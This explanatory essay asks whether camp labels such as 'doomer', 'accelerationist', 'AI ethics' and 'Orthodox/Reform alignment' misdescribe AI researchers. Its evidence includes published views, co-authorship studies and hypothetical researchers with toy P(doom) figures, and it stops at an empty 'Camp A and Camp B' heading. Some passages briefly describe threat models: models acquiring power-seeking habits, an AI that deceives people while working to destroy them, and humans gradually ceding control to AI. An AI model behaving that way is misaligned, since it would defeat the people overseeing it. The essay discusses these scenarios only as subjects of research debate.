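# Do camp labels misdescribe AI researchers with mixed or intermediate views on AI risk?

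## Camps in the AI risk debate and three ways a researcher can fail to fit one

The AI risk debate is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and what companies and governments should do about it. Journalists often explain the debate by sorting its participants into camps. In September 2026, the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) published a who's who that ran in South Africa as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). It describes three groups: doomers, who warn that AI endangers humanity; accelerationists, who want to build it quickly and oppose regulation; and a cautious middle. Euronews's *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), published the same day, put Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on one side and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on the other.

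AFP's doomers include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity, and its accelerationists include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Those placements are unsurprising, but AFP's leading example of a doomer inside the industry is Amodei, whose company builds some of the most capable AI models in the world and was then heading for a stock-market listing. AFP lists Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, last among the accelerationists, after Andreessen, two other figures from startup investing, and Huang. It classes Hinton and Bengio as doomers. The middle group consists of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and AFP names no researcher there. It puts the companies in that group because they talk about AI's dangers while building AI, and stay on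 good terms with Washington.

AFP sorted some people by what they fear, some partly by how they make their money, and the middle group by how large companies behave. This scheme has no category for a researcher who thinks AI is moderately dangerous, or for one who expects enormous changes within a few years but thinks the technology is fairly easy to make safe.

Nobody has settled how many camps there are, either. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described the tech industry as splitting into "various factions" soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. A Washington Post guide from the following month, reprinted as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, acknowledged that its subgroups "can be fairly fluid". Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) listed three factions, as AFP did,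 but different ones: people worried about far-future risks, people worried about the harm that chatbots and deepfakes were already doing, and people focused on revenue or national security.

By November 2026, Kate Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) listed six factions in American AI politics: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, is mapping politics rather than research, but her objection to two-way sorting also applies to researchers. A public tracker of spending in the 2026 midterm elections labels political committees either "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety", and she objects that these labels hide the factions. The pro-safety side spent $44.4 million. Part of that came from Anthropic-backed committees in the AI Safety faction, which hold that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading companies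 need binding rules. The rest came from AI Populists, who see the problem as who controls AI. In an earlier version of the guide, Gage calls theirs a political-economy faction and "not an AI-prediction faction". Treating the full $44.4 million as a measure of American worry about runaway AI would therefore overstate that worry.

### What the labels run together

Amodei has published his views at length, so it is easy to check whether "doomer" fits him. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) asked readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He is plainly not a doomer in that sense. AFP presumably meant something looser, perhaps a prominent person who issues warnings. Judging how well the looser sense describes him requires examining his opinions one at a time,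 and participants in the debate have a fairly standard set of questions for this.

One question is about *timelines*, or when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. The answer depends on the milestone. Amodei prefers to talk of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies. His timeline in January was short but fairly uncertain. He thought powerful AI might be one or two years away but might also be considerably further off, with a very strong chance of arriving in the next few years.

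*Takeoff* is the speed at which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research that produces better systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Amodei wrote in January that this loop had already started and that one generation of models might build the next without human help within one or two years. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he believed that the loop had been driving much faster progress since roughly that summer. Skeptics point to physical bottlenecks. According to the Substack newsletter debatearguments, believers in the loop give AGI and superintelligence nearly the same date, while skeptics separate them by decades. Two researchers who both predict AGI in 2030 can therefore expect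 very different futures.

The debate also concerns *tractability*, or how solvable a problem is. It involves two problems that people often merge. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and coordination is the political problem of getting companies and governments to slow down together.

Amodei disputes one pessimistic argument about alignment. According to this argument, a model trained on many tasks acquires a general habit of seeking power, because power helps with nearly all of them, and once it is capable enough it seeks power over humanity. Amodei replies that this is a vague argument about incentives, not a proof. It also depends on the assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a range of humanlike motives from the text they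 learn from. He keeps a weaker version of the worry. He thinks models behave strangely and unpredictably, some of this behavior will be persistent and destructive, and in a very capable system that could be enough for disaster. He concludes that misalignment is a real risk but not inevitable, and that theory alone does not show it to be probable. He and the pessimists disagree mainly about how far anyone can predict a trained system's behavior from first principles, and the disagreement has little to do with dates.

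Amodei's September essay proposes three steps toward coordination: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and a global arrangement that includes authoritarian governments. He thinks parts of the second step would be legally difficult and expects compliance with the third to be hard to verify. He also says that pacing does not mean halting. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and repeated his belief that AI can be built safely.

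The distinction matters because two people can agree completely on how dangerous an unaligned superintelligence would be and still have reason to do different work if they judge the two kinds of tractability differently. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless but a slowdown is achievable has good reason to campaign for a ban. Someone with the opposite judgments may sensibly join a company and do alignment research as fast as possible.

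*P(doom)*, a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, gets most of the attention. It depends on all the other answers and on an assumption about how people will behave in the meantime. Amodei dislikes the picture of AI development as a throw of the dice with fixed odds, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern the technology. He has a point, since "ten percent" might be a forecast that already includes a vigorous response from governments, or it might describe what happens if nobody changes course. Readers can't tell which from the figure alone, and they can't infer the person's timeline from it either.

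These questions are separate but somewhat related. If AGI comes soon, researchers have less time to work out alignment, and if takeoff is fast, they have less chance to correct a mistake. People's answers are therefore probably somewhat correlated. Camp labels depend on that correlation, and its strength among researchers is an empirical question.

Taken together, Amodei's answers don't fit the "doomer" label well. He expects powerful AI soon and a rapid takeoff, as people who are very frightened of AI typically do. But he also thinks alignment is achievable with care, considers a halt undesirable, describes humanity's odds as good, and hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is much more worried, accuses Amodei of presenting himself as the reasonable man between two extremes when, in Mowshowitz's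 view, the two sides are far from equal in merit. The complaint is partly fair, since calling oneself a moderate is easy and often useful. It is a reason to judge a person's position by his answers to particular questions rather than by where he places himself in the debate.

LeCun's answers fit his assigned company about as loosely. He opposes a slowdown and has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported. His reasons came out in Seoul that October. According to Park Ji-eun (2026), in *Yann LeCun: AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction*, a report in Korean, he argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so that no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take control. He also argued that, outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, and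 that machines will need an entirely new kind of system to understand the physical world. An investor who has bet on current models, or an executive who sells the chips they run on, has no obvious reason to agree with that. A reader who knew only that LeCun was an accelerationist would guess correctly that he is against a slowdown, and would probably guess wrongly what he thinks of the technology now on sale. (He does have a commercial interest of his own, as the founder of the company AMI Labs.)

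### Beliefs, aims and acquaintances

Part of the confusion comes from the word "camp", which can mean three things: a group of people who share beliefs about AI, a coalition with a shared policy aim, or a social network of people with the same funders, employers, conferences and friends.

People with different beliefs about AI risk often share policy aims. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), published the day before AFP's guide, reported that the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies were joining the call for a slowdown. Park names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei among the executives whose fears about losing control of AI had prompted the talk of slowing down, but AFP places OpenAI in the cautious middle and Amodei among the doomers. Max Tegmark's 2025 division of AI safety people into two camps is also based on a policy aim.

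In an older, more extreme case, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and his allies tried in July 2025 to get a moratorium through Congress that would have punished states for regulating AI. *A guide to the AI tribes*, Michel Justen's primer for journalists new to the subject, lists Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and two Republican senators as opponents, along with Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. This shared opposition is weak evidence that Bannon and Warren share a view on takeoff. Shared slogans are weak evidence of shared views too. Justen points out that supporters and opponents of AI regulation both say their policy will help America beat China, so he doesn't count "China hawks" as a group.

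A camp can also be a network. For Justen, a tribe needs shared core beliefs, camaraderie and some shared infrastructure, such as annual events, online forums or sources of money. Critics of the doomers tend to stress the money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic took early investment from the AI safety movement's most influential donors, including the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn. In the same article, Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. He is alleging organized influence, but even if every financial tie behind the allegation is real, those ties don't show what any given grantee thinks about alignment.

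People who know each other don't necessarily share beliefs about AI. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky and Shane Legg both belonged to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Justen recounts that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who soon gave their company, DeepMind, its first major funding. DeepMind became a leading AI developer, while Yudkowsky wants AI development to stop.

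A belief can also exist without a network. The idea that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, has prominent defenders, but Justen does not count it as a tribe because nobody is holding conferences or lobbying for it. Justen discloses that his own employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, gets money from Coefficient Giving, the main funder in the AI safety network. He also warns readers that knowing a person's rough affiliation is not enough to know their exact beliefs.

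Elon Musk perhaps best illustrates why a writer needs to state what "camp" means. AFP's guide mentions him among the doomers, as an early backer of OpenAI who feared what Google would do with AI and as a signatory of the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, an article about the split on the American right, groups him with Andreessen and Thiel among the "technofuturist-libertarians", on the opposite side from Bannon. Both placements are defensible, but they rest on different facts about him.

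### Intermediate, mixed and uncertain views

If a camp is defined only by shared beliefs, a researcher can still fail to fit one in at least three ways. A researcher with an *intermediate* view gives a middling answer to a single question. One with a *mixed* view gives definite answers to several questions, some typical of one camp and some of another. One with an *uncertain* view spreads probability across several outcomes, each of which a different camp considers likely.

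Three hypothetical researchers, all of whom expect AGI in 2032, show the difference. Each has a score on two questions, takeoff and alignment, from 0 (the most reassuring answer) to 10 (the most alarming).

Ana holds intermediate views. She expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take a few years, and she thinks alignment is hard but a large research effort would probably solve it. She scores 5 on both.

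Boris, who scores 9 and 1, holds a mixed view. Like many doomers, he is confident that takeoff will be over in weeks, but he is equally confident that alignment is a matter of ordinary engineering, as many of their opponents expect.

Clara is uncertain between two outcomes that she thinks are equally likely. If machine intelligence escapes its makers' control, she expects takeoff to be fast and alignment to be nearly hopeless, which scores 9 on both questions. If it behaves like other software, she thinks neither takeoff nor alignment is much of a worry, which scores 1 on both.

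Ana, Boris and Clara each have an average score of 5. A toy rule converts their scores into a P(doom) by dividing each score by ten and multiplying the two results. It multiplies them because a fast takeoff does most of its damage when alignment has failed, and failed alignment is most dangerous when nobody has time to repair it. Ana gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and Boris gets 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. For Clara, we apply the rule separately to each half of her forecast and get 81% and 1%, which average 41%.

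| Researcher | Kind of view | Takeoff | Alignment | Average score | Toy P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Intermediate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| Boris | Mixed | 9 | 1 | 5 | 9% |
| Clara | Uncertain | 9 or 1 | 9 or 1, same as takeoff | 5 | 41% |

The exact percentages are not meaningful, since they depend on the rule used. But under a different rule, the average would still hide how the answers combine. Clara's P(doom) is high because her bad answers occur together. If she treated the two questions as unrelated coin tosses, it would fall to 25%, the same as Ana's, yet she would still share none of Ana's beliefs. So P(doom) is not a reliable way to distinguish such people either.

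The three would also want different things. Ana would fund a long program of alignment research. Boris would see little need for one and might worry more about how society copes with such sudden change. Clara would especially want an experiment that showed which of her two futures to expect, since the result would move her most of the way into one camp or the other. A journalist sorting researchers into three camps would put them all in the cautious middle. A survey that forced a choice between two camps would be worse, because Boris's answer would depend on whether the wording made him think of takeoff or alignment.

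Amodei most resembles Boris, though he is less confident about alignment and shares some of Clara's doubt about dates. Real people will usually be a blend of these types.

### When a label misdescribes

A camp label misdescribes people if it leads readers to predict a person's other views wrongly, miscount how many people hold a position, or overlook a disagreement that matters for a decision. Leaving out detail does not by itself count as misdescription, because every label does that.

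AFP's label "doomer" is a passable guide to whether Amodei would support a slowdown, but a poor guide to whether he thinks disaster is likely or would shut the industry down. AFP filled the cautious middle with companies, so readers can't tell whether researchers with intermediate, mixed or uncertain views are a handful or the majority. The "pro-safety" label for campaign money has the opposite problem, because it groups together people who should be counted separately.

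The word "doomer" covers both Amodei and the mathematician Olle Häggström, which hides one of the most consequential disagreements in the debate. Both men warn of catastrophe and want AI development to go more slowly. When Amodei published his September essay, Häggström compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, when the thing to do was stop the car. In November Amodei offered something more specific. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, responded that his figure of 50 had been too generous and he should have said 85. A legislator who has to choose between slowing AI development and stopping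 it needs to know about this disagreement above all. Justen finds much the same division inside the AI safety network, where people close to Yudkowsky tend to regard Anthropic as a hypocrite and people close to the network's main funder tend to regard it as the careful company that might prevent a catastrophe.

Labels are still useful for following politics, where who will vote, pay or sign together often matters much more than why. They also help with jargon. Gage notes that "safety" means extinction risk to one faction and bias and discrimination to another, so a reader who knows the speaker's faction knows which is meant. A label can also help an interviewer decide what to ask next. If someone is described as an accelerationist, the interviewer can ask whether they think superintelligence is safe, that it is far away, or that the government should stay out of it.

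Camp labels could even describe researchers' beliefs accurately. If researchers' answers fall into distinct clusters, with few people in between, then naming the clusters is an efficient way to describe the field. Statistical tests can check for such clusters, but only after a large number of researchers have answered separate questions about timelines, takeoff and tractability.

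## The division between AI ethics and AI alignment

The best-known pair of camps among AI researchers is AI ethics and AI alignment. In the usual account, AI ethics researchers work on harm that AI is already doing, such as biased hiring software or surveillance, while alignment researchers work on the danger that a future system will escape human control. The alignment camp is also called "AI safety". *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on evaluating generative AI, calls the two groups the "AI-Ethics community" and the "AI-Safety community" for convenience.

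The dispute between the two camps became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who worked on AI's risks objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harm the industry was already causing.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the two-camp picture is false and that repeating it is harmful. When people sort themselves into two groups that disagree about everything, they stereotype each other more easily and cooperate less. Bristow and colleagues cite climate change and Covid-19 as warnings. Their essay, revised in 2024, describes a stereotype of each side and then disputes it.

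| Question | Ethics stereotype | Alignment stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Social harms such as bias, inequality and mistreatment of workers | Human extinction caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals |
| Kind of problem | Social: AI reflects and amplifies human prejudice | Technical: human objectives are very hard to specify in code |
| Recent AI hype | Unjustified | Justified |
| Developers' control over AI's effects | High, so developers are responsible | Limited by geopolitics and competition |
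| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects both | Acts on both |

(Effective altruism is a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available. Longtermism is, loosely, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now.)

Applying one of these stereotypes means inferring five answers from one. Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and the stereotypes cover two. How much that matters depends on how many researchers hold one of the other 30 combinations of views.

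### What Bristow and colleagues concede

Bristow and colleagues grant that some of the differences are real. They think one of the main disagreements is about whether anyone will build an AI that people can't control. Alignment researchers generally expect this to become possible eventually, while ethics researchers generally consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. This question is a *crux*, meaning a different answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Someone who moved from "negligible" to "likely" would have to rethink how urgent the problem is, how to divide research money and what kind of regulation is proportionate.

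The two fields also differ in their values. Alignment research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to people who already bear most of society's burdens. Two researchers could therefore agree on the probability of every outcome and still want to fund different work.

The two groups also have different manners. The essay's first version, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), describes alignment researchers going to ethics conferences and asking people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such questions may have been normal among alignment researchers, but the people they asked felt interrogated.

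However, Bristow and colleagues list a good deal of common ground. Both groups think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, and both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability. They support many of the same regulations, and both worry that design flaws built into AI today will be hard to remove later.

The list is useful, but most of it concerns companies and regulation. It contains little about what AI will be able to do, which the essay considers the crux. If nearly everyone on one side thinks the risk of uncontrollable AI is negligible and nearly everyone on the other side disagrees, the labels are quite informative about one very important belief. The essay also doesn't count the people who fit neither stereotype. Its examples include Marc Andreessen and, in the first version, the economist Tyler Cowen, neither of whom is an AI researcher.

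Some researchers and projects bridge the two sides. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, whom the essay cites, argued in *Time* in 2023 that doomsday risks are no reason to stop talking about present harms. That year, people held informal sessions alongside FAccT, a leading AI ethics conference, and alongside a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group. Stanford hosted a workshop on "sociotechnical AI safety", which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. Joint efforts also included open letters asking the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act and asking companies to protect outside researchers who test their models.

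Drawing on these examples, Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments can give different departments responsibility for different risks, so that nobody has to settle which risk matters most. Researchers can work in broad coalitions and test disputed claims, such as whether attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. Where appropriate, the public should get a say through democratic processes. Bristow and colleagues also ask people to be "surprising validators", who say openly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. This last suggestion takes little effort and is probably the most useful for judging camp labels, since people who hide their disagreements make their camp look more uniform than it is.

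### Who writes papers with whom

The best evidence that the division is real comes from co-authorship. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

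Each paper's score is the share of its matched safety and ethics keywords that are safety keywords. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Each author's score is calculated the same way from all their papers. The author network contains the 4,564 people with at least two papers and links any two who have written a paper together.

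Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations are between people on the same side. Random pairing would give about half. They also find that few people link the sides. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The top 5%, about 228 people, lie on 88.1%. (The abstract credits a similar share of the links to 5% of *papers*, but the detailed results are about authors.)

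The figures on linking authors are less striking than they look, because a few prolific people hold together almost any co-authorship network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%, so the division accounts for only a few percentage points of the concentration. Distances in the network are similarly ambiguous. Five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels, so there is some separation. But five steps connect even fewer pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

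The 83.1% figure has a different weakness, because authors get their labels from the same papers that create the ties. If two people write a safety paper together, it counts toward the safety label for both. Co-authors would therefore tend to match even if they had chosen each other without regard to field, and shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. A second network avoids the problem by treating papers as the points and linking two papers when they share an author. In that network, 71.2% of links are between papers on the same side. This is still well above half, so there is still a division, but it is weaker than the 83.1% figure suggests.

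Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27.0% are pure safety, 22.0% are pure ethics, and 51.0% are mixed. Yet the calculation behind the 83.1% figure seems to have no middle group. By the study's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the shared paper would make at least one of them mixed. The ties across the divide must therefore involve mixed authors whom the calculation counted on one side or the other.

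The figures also suggest that Roytburg and Miller sorted researchers into only two groups. They report in-group shares of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If there were 1,000 ties between safety authors, the first share would imply about 361 ties between the two groups, and the second would then imply about 773 ties between ethics authors. Of the resulting 2,134 ties, 1,773 (83.1%) would be within a group, with none left over for a third group.

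The share of these researchers who work in both fields is probably a good deal lower than 51%, because the safety keywords include ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation". An ethics researcher who describes a method carefully can therefore be counted as mixed. The study gives no way to tell how much lower the true share is.

### Separate networks and shared beliefs

Bristow et al. and Roytburg and Miller can both be right, because co-authorship depends on many things besides belief. People write papers with their supervisors, colleagues and others who use the same methods. Ethics and safety researchers could therefore form separate social networks even if their beliefs don't divide into two camps.

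Research on the two fields' papers suggests that researchers in each mostly ignore the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 were attempts to bridge them, and 32 were attacks on the other field's framing. Such attacks get much of the publicity but make up less than 1% of the papers.

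The two fields nevertheless work on several of the same problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the fields overlap most directly on what values an AI system should have. Papers that bridge the fields often take a safety technique, such as training a model on human judgments of its answers, and apply it to an ethical question, such as whose judgments should count.

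In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety and ethics. Their main areas were technical research, social research, governance or philosophy, and 77 identified with more than one research area. Each rated the risk of four scenarios, including human extinction and the erosion of programmers' skills. The disciplines largely agreed on how serious the risks were, even though the technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines.

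This evidence is only suggestive. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the two fields together and presumably attracts people who favor doing so. Their categories are disciplines, so "technical" is only a rough stand-in for "alignment". They also defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, so a researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely but uniquely terrible could give it the same rating as one who thinks it fairly likely. This matters because the crux that Bristow and colleagues identify is about likelihood.

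Readers may also infer too much about a researcher's beliefs from the word "safety". Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found 2,182 safety papers, under a narrower definition of safety than Roytburg and Miller's. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about deceptive behavior, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of AI systems. Someone can easily write a paper on interpretability without expecting AI to destroy humanity.

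Silva and Oduro also found that 77.8% of ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with only 11.3% of safety papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Abstracts are a poor guide to researchers' private opinions, but a government that took advice only from safety researchers would hear very little about racial discrimination.

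### Does a third camp help?

Some writers respond to the problems with a two-camp division by adding a third camp. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sort people into three factions, largely by whether they talk about safety, ethics or national security. Their "doomsayers" and "reformers" roughly correspond to the alignment and ethics camps. Their "warriors" include executives such as Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, partly because these executives favor regulations that would protect their companies from smaller rivals.

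A post on the forum LessWrong, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, divides the debate differently, into doomers, realists and boosters, and predicts how each would answer three questions. It draws this division from the 2023 Munk Debate, in which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. LeCun and Mitchell had different reasons. LeCun stressed AI's benefits and thought engineers would solve its problems, while Mitchell doubted that AI would become so powerful in the near term and worried more about jobs and disinformation.

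| Camp | Is extinction a serious risk now? | Is too little regulation the greater danger? | Is AGI likely within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realists | No | Yes | No |
| Boosters | No | No | Yes |

On each question, a different camp disagrees with the other two. Dividing people into three camps is better than dividing them into two because it separates those who reject the extinction argument but want opposite things from regulators. This table would have helped a journalist covering the Munk Debate explain it better.

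The scheme works less well for sorting people. Its three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations, but the table includes only three. LeCun, the booster in the debate, fits the last column poorly because he has doubts about current AI. Mitchell has acknowledged that existential risk is possible but ranks it below other problems. A commenter on the post pointed out that Bengio worries about both extinction and powerful people misusing AI. The commenter also noted that the scheme has no place for Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who publicly take extinction seriously while building AI as fast as they can.

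The third camp also has different members in different schemes. The LessWrong post counts both Timnit Gebru, who fears the power of large technology companies, and Klon Kitchen, who fears China's power, as realists. Under Schneier and Sanders's rule, Gebru is a reformer and Kitchen would be a warrior.

In the comments, the post's author conceded that describing positions is different from describing people, many of whom have complicated and changing views. Another commenter pointed out a gap that relabeling would not fix. People who think AI is neither advancing very fast nor especially dangerous tend to find the subject less important, so they seldom join the debate, and anyone who defines the camps by watching debates will tend to miss them.

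## Splits proposed inside the AI safety community: Aaronson in 2022 and Tegmark in 2025

People who agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe also sort one another into camps. In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, divided them by their beliefs and working habits. In October 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, divided them by whether they thought anyone should be racing to build superintelligence. Each belonged to one of the camps he described. Readers responded to both at length, and many explained why they didn't fit the camps.

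### Orthodox and Reform alignment

Aaronson wrote *Reform AI Alignment* nearly halfway through a year at OpenAI. Critics often dismissed AI alignment as a religion, and he replied that if it was one, it was now big enough to have a Reform branch as well as an Orthodox one, as Judaism does. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he founded, epitomized the Orthodox branch. Aaronson counted himself in the Reform branch, which as far as he could tell included a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences between the two branches.

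| Subject | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome | A few elite engineers over the next decade or two | AI together with wars, politics and other risks, which all affect one another |
| Public outreach | Of limited value | Close to a moral duty |
| Main danger | An AI that deceives people while working to destroy them | At least as much, bad people using powerful AI as a weapon |
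| Safety research on existing systems | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to learn which ideas work |
| Speed | Hours or days from harmless-looking to plotting | A slow disaster, visible decades ahead |
| A "pivotal act", meaning a drastic step that stops anyone from building misaligned AI | Much discussed | Might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent |
| Mainstream science | Too slow to rely on | Needs to be won over |
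| Power of intelligence alone | Enough to find a way to take over | Limited without electricity, machinery and probably human allies |

The list mixes forecasts, such as how long a takeoff will last, with strategies, such as courting the public, and two people with the same forecast can easily disagree about strategy. It also doesn't include a direct question about how likely alignment is to succeed, or about P(doom). A commenter, Davide Orsucci, suggested that P(doom) might be another difference between the branches and asked for Aaronson's figure. A reader who took "Reform" to mean relaxed would have misjudged Aaronson, who put the chance of human extinction within a century at one in six or more and expected AI to have played some part if it happened.

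Daniel Kokotajlo, then a forecaster at OpenAI, answered for the Orthodox side point by point. He accepted the first four contrasts as lopsided but basically right, and called the last four unfair. He wrote that Orthodox people also worry that a pivotal act could backfire, but they expect someone to build a misaligned AI if nobody acts. On speed, he said that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned figures such as six months, and that his own estimate was a few months to a few years.

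Aaronson then proposed that a takeoff of a year or less would count as "FOOM", the community's word for an explosive takeoff, that one of a decade or more would not, and that anything in between would be indeterminate. Kokotajlo's range starts inside FOOM and extends into the indeterminate zone, so even the thread's most thorough defender of Orthodoxy did not give a clearly Orthodox answer about takeoff. He and Aaronson disagreed much more about the danger from human misuse. Kokotajlo thought AI would let people destroy the world perhaps a year before it could do so on its own, and he put the chance that people would destroy it in that year at about 5%. Aaronson guessed that the gap would be decades, which could make misuse the main problem for most of a researcher's career rather than the side issue it would be if the gap were a year.

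Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, gave the clearest example of a mixed view. She thought nobody knew enough to predict the speed of takeoff, but she described how a slow one could also end badly. People would gradually put AI in charge of everything because it was cheaper and better, patch over the accidents, and eventually face an AI civilization that already ran the systems they depended on. She considered an isolated AI's power to seize the world a fairly minor point. A person can accept Aaronson's slow disaster, doubt that intelligence alone is enough for a takeover, and still be about as frightened as the Orthodox.

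Two readers scored themselves on the list. A commenter called Ilio sided with Reform on five points, Orthodox on two (public outreach and mainstream science) and neither on one. Another reader agreed with six statements on one side and two on the other, and asked whether a single factor lay behind the eight answers. The usual way to find out is factor analysis, which checks whether one underlying score per person accounts for most of the correlation between many people's answers. The second reader suspected that such a factor existed but was weak, and later said that some of the answers go together for good reasons. For example, people who expect AGI to come from larger versions of current systems have more reason to study current systems.

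A six-to-two score could arise whether or not people belong to sides. If everyone belonged to a side and each answer had a 75% chance of matching it, the average person would match on six of the eight points, and only about one person in ten would match on all eight. But if the answers were unrelated coin tosses, 29% of people would still have a score at least as lopsided as six to two. Two readers who chose to comment aren't enough to show which is true. Their scores do show that even the better-fitting of the two labels can be wrong about a quarter of a person's opinions.

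A commenter who signed as "I" accepted that the field had clusters but thought Aaronson's views ran "through them" rather than between them. For instance, many people who worry about AI don't expect doom but are still wary of public advocacy. Another reader defended the list as a teaching aid, since it shows an outsider who thinks there is one kind of AI safety person that there are at least two. An insider sees that they agree with each side on something and concludes that the picture is too simple. This defense seems right, provided the outsider eventually reaches the same conclusion.

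Within six months, the meaning of "Reform" also changed from a set of beliefs to a way of working. Aaronson (2023), in slides also called *Reform AI Alignment*, presented it alongside AI ethics, whose proponents worried about an AI dystopia, and AI alignment, whose proponents worried about a "paperclipalypse", in which an AI destroys humanity while pursuing a trivial goal. Reform now meant starting wherever progress was possible, "whatever the worry". He said progress generally required data or a clear mathematical theory. By that definition, a researcher with Orthodox fears could be Reform by running experiments.

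### Camp A and Camp B

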